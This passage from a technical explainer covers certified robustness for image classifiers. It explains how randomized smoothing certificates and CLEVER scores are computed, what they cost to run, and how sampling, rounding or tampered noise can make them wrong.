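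### Why the two samples must be separate

The confidence bound assumes that the class was chosen before the votes were counted. Suppose the base classifier gives each of two classes a probability of exactly one half. If the class is chosen in advance, the probability that its bound exceeds one half by chance is at most 0.001. If the class with the most votes is chosen after the count, a chance excess for either class produces a false certificate, so the limit doubles to 0.002.

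This shortcut can cause at most a doubling, because no more than two classes can have a probability near one half. Using a fresh sample avoids the doubling. If the first sample picks the wrong class, the second has no bias towards it, and the procedure normally abstains.

### Predicting without a radius

CERTIFY takes too much computation to run on every input in daily use, and many applications need only the class. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, which classifies one sample of n noisy copies of the input and compares the vote counts of the top two classes. It returns the class with more votes if a two-sided binomial test at level α rejects the hypothesis that the two are equally likely, and abstains otherwise. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes if only two classes receive any. PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's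 with probability at most α.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of images with n = 100, 4 percent with n = 1,000 and 1 percent with n = 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65 to 69 percent, because most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that the smoothed classifier misclassifies anyway.

An attacker can exploit abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius. The perturbation cannot change the smoothed classifier's class, but it can push the vote close to a tie, and PREDICT will then often abstain. Users who count an abstention as a failure need a larger vote margin than the certificate provides.

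### Why the radius holds

Moving the input by δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ. We know only that the region where the base classifier predicts the leading class contains at least a fraction p_A of the original distribution. In the worst case, that region contains as little of the shifted distribution as this condition allows.

To build that region, one should include the points that are likely before the shift and unlikely after it. The ratio of the new density to the old at a point z is

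exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case region therefore starts with the points farthest back, opposite to δ, and extends forward until it holds a share p_A. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is why the worst-case classifier introduced earlier has that shape.

The flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is 0.57 in the worked example. A Gaussian cloud has more than half its mass on the side of the boundary that contains its centre, so the leading class keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary. This happens when ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

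No larger radius can be certified from p_A alone. The base classifier could be the half-space, which has the same p_A, and a perturbation slightly longer than the radius can change its smoothed prediction.

A particular smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The base classifier answers "1" everywhere except between −0.61 and 0.61. At zero, it answers "1" under noise only 54 percent of the time, so the certified radius is 0.1. But moving the input away from zero makes a "1" more likely, so the smoothed prediction never changes.

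Cohen and colleagues also attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that the attack succeeded 17 percent of the time with perturbations up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53 percent of the time with perturbations up to twice the radius. For about half of the images, the certified radius was therefore probably within a factor of two of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

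### Choosing σ

The radius is σ multiplied by a number that depends on the vote. Raising σ scales up the radius for a given vote, but it also hides more of the image and makes the vote less decisive. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, so at σ = 0.25 no input can have a certified radius of 1.0, however good the network is.

The choice of σ therefore depends on the target radius. Of the three noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the best was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, 0.5 for a radius of 1.0, and 1.0 for a radius of 2.0, which is half the radius in each case. Certifying a radius of 2σ requires a p_A of at least 0.977.

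*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of larger noise, with the same σ for training and smoothing. The table shows some of the averages. In the second column, misclassified images count as having a radius of zero.

| σ | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correctly classified images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
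|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The third column rises throughout, so reporting it alone could make the noisiest classifier look the most robust. But the mean radius over all images stops growing at about σ = 0.5.

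The loss of accuracy is also uneven across classes. At σ = 1.0, one classifier recognised 68 percent of ships but only 22 percent of cats. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the decision regions. If other classes surround a class's region, large noise moves many copies of an input out of it, so the region shrinks under smoothing and can vanish. They also prove that training on noise does not necessarily fix this. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a class that the smoothed classifier almost never predicts correctly.

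A suitable σ also depends on image resolution. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so a classifier for images with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that it can then certify twice the radius. But changing every pixel by a fixed amount also has twice the ℓ2 norm at the higher resolution, so the doubled radius does not cover a larger change of this kind.

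### Training on noise or removing it first

A useful radius requires a base classifier that classifies noisy images correctly. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise vector has a typical ℓ2 norm of 14 on a CIFAR-10 image and 97 on an ImageNet image, while the radius in the worked example was 0.57. Images this noisy are unlike anything in a training set of clean images.

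Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks that had been trained without noise. On ImageNet, the median accuracy across classes fell from 78 percent without noise to 10 percent at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.25. Certificates for such a classifier are valid but mostly useless, because it gives nearly every noisy image one of the same few labels.

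The usual remedy, which Cohen and colleagues adopted from earlier work, is to add fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ to every training image. This increases the computation needed for training, can lower accuracy on clean images, and prevents certifying an existing network without further training.

The other remedy is a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise before the image reaches the base classifier. Salman and colleagues introduced this as denoised smoothing in 2020. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together act as a single base classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to predict the noise in an image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes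 how this works. At each noise level t, a diffusion model multiplies the image by √ᾱ_t and adds noise of standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ_t). One picks the level at which √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) is closest to σ, multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ_t, and uses the model to remove all the noise in a single step. Using many small steps would take longer and let errors accumulate.

Denoising does not recover the original image x exactly. If the true noise is σε and the model predicts σε̃, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̃), so any error in the prediction is multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the denoised image grew steadily with σ. They therefore train the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoised image as misleading as possible, and report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

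Lin and colleagues propose a method that uses neither remedy. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, use it to derive an approximate distribution over classes, and draw votes from that distribution. The confidence bound covers the randomness of those draws, but the votes come from the approximation rather than from running the network on noisy images. They offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, but its validity still depends on how well a linear approximation holds across noise vectors as long as those above, so it needs more scrutiny than a CERTIFY radius.

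### Certified accuracy

The tables below give the certified accuracy, in percent, that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports at several ℓ2 radii for n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. The rows with a single σ use the off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. The last two rows of each table show Multiscale (Jeong and Shin, 2024) and dual smoothing, which both choose σ separately for each input and fine-tune part of the system.

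| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
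| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zeros come from the ceiling on the radius, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples.

In 2019, the noise-trained ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues certified 57, 46, 37 and 29 percent of ImageNet images at radii of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with σ = 0.5. The newer figures are 6 to 18 points higher, but they come from far larger networks, a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, however, the 2019 classifier certified slightly more images than the denoised one, with 34 percent at radius 0.5 and 17 percent at 1.25. The 2019 experiments used ten times as many samples, but at these radii that probably accounts for less than a point. Errors in the denoiser, which grow with σ, are a likelier cause.

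### Letting σ vary from input to input

The theorem compares x with x + δ under one smoothed classifier, so both must use the same σ. The best σ differs between images, but *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that computing the noise from the input breaks this assumption. For example, a rule might assign σ = 0.5 to an image for which CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.6. If the same rule assigns σ = 0.25 to a perturbed image at distance 0.3, a different smoothed classifier handles that image, and the certificate does not apply to it.

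*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) chooses the σ that maximises each input's radius and keeps a memory of earlier inputs to make the certificates valid. Later inputs that fall in an already certified region must use that region's σ. The answers therefore depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and the system cannot process inputs in parallel.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods that vary σ with the input lacked formal guarantees. They also proved that a smoothly varying σ can change only very slowly when the input has many dimensions, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions nearly always has a norm close to σ√d. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.50 has a norm of about 27.7 ± 0.4, and noise with σ = 0.52 has a norm of about 28.8. The two noise distributions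 hardly overlap, so a worst-case base classifier can return different classes on each.

Dual smoothing avoids this by choosing σ from a short list and certifying the choice. The first smoothed classifier predicts which σ suits the input, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which that prediction stays the same. The second uses the chosen σ to make the class prediction, which has its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage uses an error probability of α/2, so the total is at most α, even if the two errors are correlated.

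Varying σ is useful when one system has to do reasonably well at both small and large radii. Someone who cares about only one radius should tune a single σ for it. On ImageNet, at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels certifies more images than dual smoothing. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing beats the best fixed σ only at the largest radius.

### What the guarantee covers

CERTIFY returns an ℓ2 radius for one input. This radius implies only a weak guarantee in the ℓ∞ norm, because it shrinks by a factor of √d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.57 allows an ℓ∞ change of about 2.6 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and less than half a step on ImageNet. The guarantee covers a rotation or change of lighting only if the resulting ℓ2 change to the image is within the radius.

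The error probability α applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average in the worst case. Published certified accuracy usually ignores this. Cohen and colleagues give a correction: if CERTIFY returns the right class and a sufficient radius on a share s of m images, the true certified accuracy on those images is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no lower than

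( s − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

For s = 0.49, m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 0.48. The choice of test images adds more uncertainty. Certified accuracy on 500 images estimates certified accuracy on the whole population of images with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

### What can void a certificate

The simplest mistake is to deploy the base classifier instead of the smoothed one, which voids the certificate. Changing σ, the denoiser or the weights after certification also voids it. The noise has to be in the same units as the reported radius. If the software rescales pixel values before adding noise, σ and the radius refer to the rescaled values.

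The binomial bound requires independent votes. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. CERTIFY would give it a large but meaningless radius. A more likely mistake is leaving a network's batch normalisation in training mode, which makes the answer for each noisy copy depend on the other copies in its batch.

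Selecting among results can raise the error probability more than using one sample for both steps of CERTIFY does. If someone runs CERTIFY ten times on an input and keeps the largest radius, the error probability can rise from 0.001 to nearly 0.01. Trying several values of σ on one input and reporting the largest radius has the same effect, as does adding samples until the radius looks large enough. Dividing α by the number of attempts corrects for the repeated runs and the multiple values of σ, but adding samples until the radius looks large enough requires a bound designed for that procedure.

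The theorem applies only if the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with a widely used random number generator so that its Gaussian samples had the wrong distribution, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with it. In the most effective version, 28 percent of the radii they compared were more than 1.5 times the correct value, and one was 81 times the correct value. The generator still passed the randomness tests of the US standards institute NIST, which are run on the raw bits and not on the Gaussian numbers made from them. It is worth testing the noise itself, for example by comparing its variance, symmetry and tails with those of a true Gaussian.

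Rounding can make a certified radius wrong even when the random number generator is sound. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the last digits of the rounded sum can reveal the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number as input and exploits this. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around the value 210/255, but the prediction is different at zero, which is 0.82 away. They extended the method to images with a classifier that has certified radii of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

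These classifiers were constructed deliberately. Voráček and Hein also tested ordinary networks and found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and those from a corrected procedure that allows for rounding. The corrected procedure takes almost no extra computation for inputs such as 8-bit images, so it is worth using when the supplier of a model might gain from a false certificate.

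## What each method costs to run

Nearly all the computing time in both methods goes to running the network, so the number of passes through it is the best first measure of how long they take. For one input and one rival class, CLEVER needs N_b × N_s gradient evaluations, each with a forward and a backward pass. The other steps take almost no time. Computing the margin takes one forward pass, and the Weibull fit has three parameters and uses only N_b numbers, usually 500.

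Randomized smoothing takes n₀ + n forward passes per input, which is 100,100 with the usual settings of Cohen and colleagues. This number does not depend on how many classes there are, because each noisy copy gets one predicted class and the radius depends only on the candidate class's share of those predictions. CERTIFY uses all the passes even when it abstains.

If F is the time for one forward pass, B the time for one backward pass and K the number of classes, the costs for one input are:

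- CLEVER with one rival class: N_b × N_s × (F + B)
- CLEVER with every rival class, run separately: (K − 1) × N_b × N_s × (F + B)
- randomized smoothing: (n₀ + n) × F

Both methods repeat the full computation for each new input. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE*, a paper on faster smoothing, that the standard smoothing procedure estimates p_A from scratch for every input. CLEVER also has to search a new ball around each input. Trying three values of σ in smoothing, or of R in CLEVER, triples the computation.

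In the smoothing formula, F includes everything that runs on a noisy copy. If a denoiser precedes the classifier, each of the 100,100 passes runs both networks. Dual smoothing certifies two smoothed classifiers, so it needs two sets of noisy copies.

### Why a gradient takes more time and memory

A backward pass works back from the output through the layers. At each layer, it turns the gradient with respect to the layer's output into the gradient with respect to its input. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix, this step multiplies the gradient by the transposed matrix, which takes as much arithmetic as the forward step. Computing the gradient with respect to the input image requires one forward and one backward pass, so it takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

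Training a network takes more arithmetic because the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights, which adds another multiplication of similar size at each layer. Park and colleagues follow the common convention of counting one backward pass as two forward passes, so a gradient evaluation equals three. CLEVER doesn't need the weight gradients, but some software computes them unless the user turns them off. For planning, two to three forward passes per gradient evaluation is a reasonable range, though the actual ratio depends on the network and the software.

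Computing gradients also takes more memory than a forward pass alone. In a plain forward pass, the software can discard a layer's output as soon as later layers have used it. For a backward pass, it normally keeps every layer's output until the pass is finished. A ResNet-50's convolution layers produce about 11 million numbers for one ImageNet image, or 44 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Keeping these for 1,024 points at once would take about 45 gigabytes, four times the memory of the GTX 1080 Ti graphics card that Weng and colleagues used.

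The usual solution is to process the points in smaller groups, whose size, the hardware batch size, is separate from N_s. Sixteen groups of 64 points give the same 1,024 gradient norms as one group of 1,024, and therefore the same largest norm. A larger group does not change the number of passes, but it usually takes less time per point because it keeps more of the processor busy, until the processor is fully occupied or the memory is full.

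Users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can easily confuse N_s with the hardware batch size, because the toolbox's CLEVER functions call N_s batch_size. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an interface in which the function that returns predictions has its own hardware batch size, but the function that returns gradients does not. Someone who runs out of memory and lowers batch_size therefore lowers N_s, which changes the data used in the Weibull fit.

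Smoothing needs no gradients, so it can use larger hardware batches than CLEVER and is easier to run quickly. Both methods split easily across several graphics cards because the result at one random point does not depend on the others. Ten cards would cut a 110-second certification to about 11 seconds, with the same total processor time. Running the network in 16-bit arithmetic can also save time, but the certificate then applies to the 16-bit network, so that is the version to deploy.

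### What rival classes can share

If an untargeted CLEVER score uses a separate run for each rival class, as in the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, each run draws new points and repeats all the forward passes.

Much of this repetition is unnecessary. One forward pass gives the scores of all the classes at a point, so the rival classes can use the same points and the same forward passes. They cannot share the backward passes, because one backward pass gives the gradient of only one quantity, here the margin over one rival class. The cost of an untargeted score with shared points is

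N_b × N_s × (F + (K − 1) × B).

Sharing the sampled points among rival classes saves 44 percent of the work with ten classes and almost half with a thousand, if a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long, the saving with a thousand classes is a third. Each rival's estimate is as accurate as before, but the errors become correlated because an unlucky set of points affects every estimate.

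The toolbox's gradient function can return the gradient for one chosen class or for all classes. The second option suits an untargeted score on a small dataset. On ImageNet, the gradients of 1,000 classes at 1,024 points would fill more than 600 gigabytes, so a program should discard each gradient after computing its norm. For a targeted score on ImageNet, requesting every class takes 1,000 backward passes per point, while a single pass through the difference f_c − f_j gives the same result.

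### Running times of CLEVER

Weng and colleagues report how long one batch of 1,024 gradient evaluations took for each of their ImageNet networks on a single GTX 1080 Ti. The other columns in the table show that time multiplied by the number of batches and rival classes.

| Network | One batch | One rival class, N_b = 50 | One rival class, N_b = 500 | 999 rival classes, N_b = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
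| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes | 17 days |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 29 days |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 minutes | 74 minutes | 51 days |

The last column assumes a separate run for each rival class. If the classes shared sample points, the ResNet-50 would still need 14 to 19 days for one image. This running time is probably why Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Even with ten classes, an untargeted score at their settings takes 4.6 million backward passes per image.

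At the times in the table, computing targeted scores for the 100 ImageNet images and three target classes of the 2018 comparison would take one card about 208 hours for the ResNet-50 and about 700 hours for all three networks. Scoring the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set against one target class each would take one card about four years with N_b = 500.

At the same speed, the 51,200 gradient evaluations in Zhang's example would take about four minutes per rival class.

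A CLEVER run is easy to extend because its batches are independent. Someone who has run 50 batches and wants 100 can keep the existing maxima and run only 50 more. A smoothing run can't be extended this way with the usual confidence bound, so users have to fix the number of samples, n, in advance.

### Running times of randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues report that, with n = 100,000 samples per image, certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 takes 110 seconds and certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-110 takes 15 seconds. They ran the CIFAR-10 test on an RTX 2080 Ti but don't name the graphics card for ImageNet, which Park and colleagues take to be the same one. The times differ because of the networks and the image sizes, not the number of classes.

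Park and colleagues calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 64 days on one card. Cohen and colleagues certified a subset of 500 images instead, which takes about 15 hours for each value of σ. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, which takes about 42 hours for each σ.

Lin and colleagues measured standard smoothing again in 2026, also with n = 100,000. The table shows their times next to those from 2019.

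| Source | Hardware | Dataset | Network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 15 s |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s |
| Lin and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s |
| Lin and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s |
| Lin and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s |
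| Lin and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s |
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 110 s |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 123.5 s |

The A100 is a data-centre card, yet it cut the time for the ResNet-110 by only about a third. The two ImageNet times are similar, even though the A100 ran ViT-B/16, a transformer that needs roughly four times as much arithmetic per image as the ResNet-50 in the other measurement.

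The Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4 are small computers that people build into robots and other devices. On the Raspberry Pi, one certificate took eleven and a half minutes, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small. Lin and colleagues explain that such devices have too little memory and processing power to run many noisy copies at once, so they lose most of the benefit of batching. Networks trained with and without noise took exactly the same time to certify, as the formula predicts.

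Smoothing also slows ordinary predictions, but CLEVER does not. After a CLEVER evaluation, the base network still classifies each input with one forward pass. A smoothed classifier has to run the network on n noisy copies of each input and take a vote. Cohen and colleagues report 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction with n = 100, so a million predictions would take about 42 hours on one GPU. At the speed of their certification runs, a million single passes would take less than 20 minutes. In a system that handles many inputs, voting can soon use more computing time than the original evaluation.

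### Where the two budgets meet

In published timings on a ResNet-50, CLEVER took 2,500 seconds to run 500 batches with one rival class, 23 times as long as one smoothing certificate. These times are not directly comparable, because CLEVER ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, which is older than the RTX 2080 Ti used for smoothing, and the two groups used different software. Counting passes through the network removes these differences. If each gradient evaluation counts as two passes, 500 batches of 1,024 points take 1,024,000 passes, about 10 times as many as smoothing. If it counts as three, the ratio is about 15.

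The next table shows how many points per batch CLEVER could use with one rival class before it needs more computation than smoothing's 100,100 forward passes.

| N_b | N_s if a gradient costs two forward passes | N_s if a gradient costs three forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,001 | 667 |
| 100 | 500 | 334 |
| 250 | 200 | 133 |
| 500 | 100 | 67 |

With N_s kept at 1,024, the two compute budgets are equal at 49 batches if a gradient takes as much compute as two forward passes, and at 33 batches if it takes as much as three. Based on the published times, they are equal at only 22 batches, but that figure includes the difference between the machines.

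Weng and colleagues used 500 batches for their main results and also tried 50, 100 and 250. With 50 batches and one rival class, CLEVER takes about as much compute as smoothing if each gradient evaluation counts as two passes, and about one and a half times as much if it counts as three. CLEVER therefore takes less compute than smoothing only with far fewer batches than the main results used. Using fewer than 50 batches saves time but may not give a usable score.

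For untargeted scores, smoothing clearly takes less compute than CLEVER because its radius already covers a change to any other class. On CIFAR-10, even with shared points and the gradients that take less compute, CLEVER could use only about 10 batches of 1,024 points before it needed more compute than smoothing. On ImageNet, the same budget would allow about 100 points in total, less than a tenth of one batch. No setting near the tested ones lets CLEVER compute an untargeted ImageNet score with less compute than a smoothing certificate.

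The comparison also depends on n, the number of noisy copies. Smoothing with n = 10,000 takes about 11 seconds per image on Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, a tenth of the time for n = 100,000, and CLEVER can run only a tenth as many batches in that time. A CLEVER score with 500 batches and one rival class takes as much computation as smoothing with about a million noisy copies.

None of the papers that report these times ran both methods on the same network and machine. Weng et al. published before Cohen et al., who compared smoothing with three other certified defences but not with CLEVER. Lin et al. and Park et al. compared smoothing only with faster versions of it.

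Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds works out to 1.1 milliseconds per forward pass. If a gradient evaluation on the same machine took two to three times as long, a CLEVER score for one rival class would take roughly 19 to 28 minutes with 500 batches of 1,024 points, or two to three minutes with 50 batches.

Anyone who has the network can replace this estimate with a measurement in a few minutes by timing a few hundred forward passes and a few hundred gradient evaluations on the machine that will run the method, each at the largest hardware batch size that fits in memory. The timing should exclude the first few runs, because software often does extra work when it starts. Putting the two times into the formulas gives the running time of either method at any setting.

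## What too few samples do to a CLEVER score

Nearly all the time spent computing a CLEVER score goes into gradient evaluations, so drawing fewer points is the obvious way to save time. If the score uses the largest sampled gradient norm directly, fewer points make the estimated radius larger on average. With the extreme-value fit, fewer points can make it larger or smaller, and there is no way to tell which from the output.

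### The direction of the error

Let M be the largest gradient norm among the sampled points and L the true local Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. The sampled points all lie in the ball, so M cannot exceed L, and the margin divided by M is at least the margin divided by L. Adding points can only raise M or leave it unchanged. The estimated radius therefore starts too large and shrinks towards the correct value as the sample grows.

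Suppose the margin is 2 and L is 4, so the rule gives a radius of 0.5. If the largest of ten sampled norms is 1.6, the estimated radius is 1.25, and it falls to 0.8 if another 90 points raise the largest norm to 2.5. With very few points, the quotient can exceed R, in which case the score is capped at R.

Because M is at most L, the margin divided by M is a firm upper limit on the radius that the margin-over-Lipschitz rule could certify in that ball, even when the sample is small. In the example, ten points are enough to show that the rule cannot certify a radius above 1.25.

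The claim that M cannot exceed L has a minor exception. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, point out that automatic differentiation can return a wrong gradient exactly at a kink. They write the function x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Randomly drawn points almost never land exactly on a kink, so this error hardly affects a sampled maximum.

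Even when underestimated constants make a score larger than the rule justifies, the network can still be robust within that radius, because the rule assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate all the way. On ResNet-50, with the runner-up class as target, the average score was 0.134 and the average attack distance was 0.212. If the true constants were 1.5 times the estimates, the rule would give a radius of only about 0.09, but a score of 0.134 would still be consistent with the attack distance. Scores below the attack distances are therefore weak evidence that the estimated constants are accurate.

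### An example with a known constant

The size of the error depends on how rare steep points are. Suppose that the chance of a gradient norm lying within a fraction t of L is t^c. If c = 1, the norms are spread evenly between 0 and L. If c = 10, only one norm in 1,024 is above L/2. The expected largest norm among N independent draws is approximately

L · (1 − Γ(1 + 1/c) · N^(−1/c)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which lies between 0.88 and 1 here. The table gives the expected maximum as a share of L, computed from the exact formula, with the resulting overestimate of the radius in brackets.

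| Gradients drawn | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 (1.1 times) | 0.59 (1.7 times) | 0.25 (4.0 times) |
| 100 | 0.99 (1.01 times) | 0.81 (1.2 times) | 0.40 (2.5 times) |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (1.00 times) | 0.91 (1.1 times) | 0.52 (1.9 times) |
| 51,200 | 1.00 (1.00 times) | 0.98 (1.02 times) | 0.68 (1.5 times) |
| 512,000 | 1.00 (1.00 times) | 0.99 (1.01 times) | 0.74 (1.3 times) |

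Halving the gap between the sampled maximum and L takes about 2^c times as many draws, which is twice as many for c = 1 and 1,024 times as many for c = 10. For c = 10, bringing the radius within 10 percent of the correct value would take about 16 billion gradients. At the speed Weng and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, computing them on one graphics card would take nearly two and a half years.

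Small samples can also reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose both have a margin of 2, network A has L = 4 and c = 1, and network B has L = 6 and c = 10. The rule gives radii of 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. With ten draws each, the radii are about 0.55 for A and 1.34 for B, so the less robust network looks more than twice as robust. With 1,000 draws, B still looks more robust, at 0.64 against 0.50. At 512,000 draws, B is at 0.45 and the order is correct.

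Someone running CLEVER doesn't know c and cannot determine it from a small sample. For any threshold, the share of gradient norms below it differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between a network with constant L and c = 10 and one with constant 2L and c = 20. Yet the rule gives the second network half the radius of the first. Telling them apart with 95 percent reliability would take about 2,000 draws, even for someone who knew that these were the only two possibilities.

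### Why steep points can be so rare

The exponent c depends on the shape of the gradient norm near its peak and on the number of dimensions. Suppose the norm has a single smooth peak inside the ball and falls off with the square of the distance from it. The points where the norm is within a fraction t of its peak value then form a small region whose width is proportional to √t. In d dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so c = d/2 near the peak.

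This gives c = 1 for an input with two numbers and c = 10 for an input with 20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so c could be as high as 1,536 if the gradient norm varies in every direction, but it is much lower if the norm varies in only a few. The column for c = 10 is therefore not an extreme case for an image classifier.

*SCORE* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to justify an extreme-value fit in control theory, where it estimates the worst violation of a stability condition over a region of states. If the function changes polynomially near its maximum, the reverse Weibull family is the right choice for the sampled maxima in the limit, but the end point can still be hard to estimate.

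ReLU networks behave differently because their gradient is constant within each linear region. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U units, Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm takes at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) different values, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. With three units and two inputs, there are at most seven values. The chance of drawing a given value is the share of the ball's volume taken up by regions with that gradient norm. The sampled maximum is too low by an unknown amount until a point lands in the steepest region, and exact after that.

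### What the fit adds and how it fails

The extreme-value fit uses the spread of the batch maxima to estimate how far above them the end point lies. With enough batches and a suitable distribution, this can remove most of the bias.

The difficulty is easiest to see in another common notation for the reverse Weibull distribution, which *SCORE* also uses. It has a location μ, where the maxima cluster, a scale σ, which measures their spread, and a shape ξ, which equals −1/c_W. The end point is

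μ − σ/ξ, with ξ below zero.

When ξ is close to zero, a small error in it changes the end point a lot. In the example with c = 10 and batches of 1,024 points, the batch maxima have μ = 0.5L, σ = 0.05L and ξ = −0.1, so the end point is 0.5L + 0.5L = L. If the fit returns −0.05 for ξ and the correct values for μ and σ, the end point becomes 1.5L and the radius is a third too small. If it returns −0.2 for ξ, the end point becomes 0.75L and the radius is a third too large.

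By standard large-sample theory, the standard error of ξ in this example is roughly 0.63/√N_b. The next table shows the effect of estimating ξ one standard error too high or too low, with μ and σ held at their correct values. About a third of runs have larger errors than this.

| N_b | Standard error of ξ | End point if ξ is too low | End point if ξ is too high | Radius relative to the correct value |
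|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.89L | 1.2L | 0.84 to 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.81L | 1.9L | 0.54 to 1.2 |
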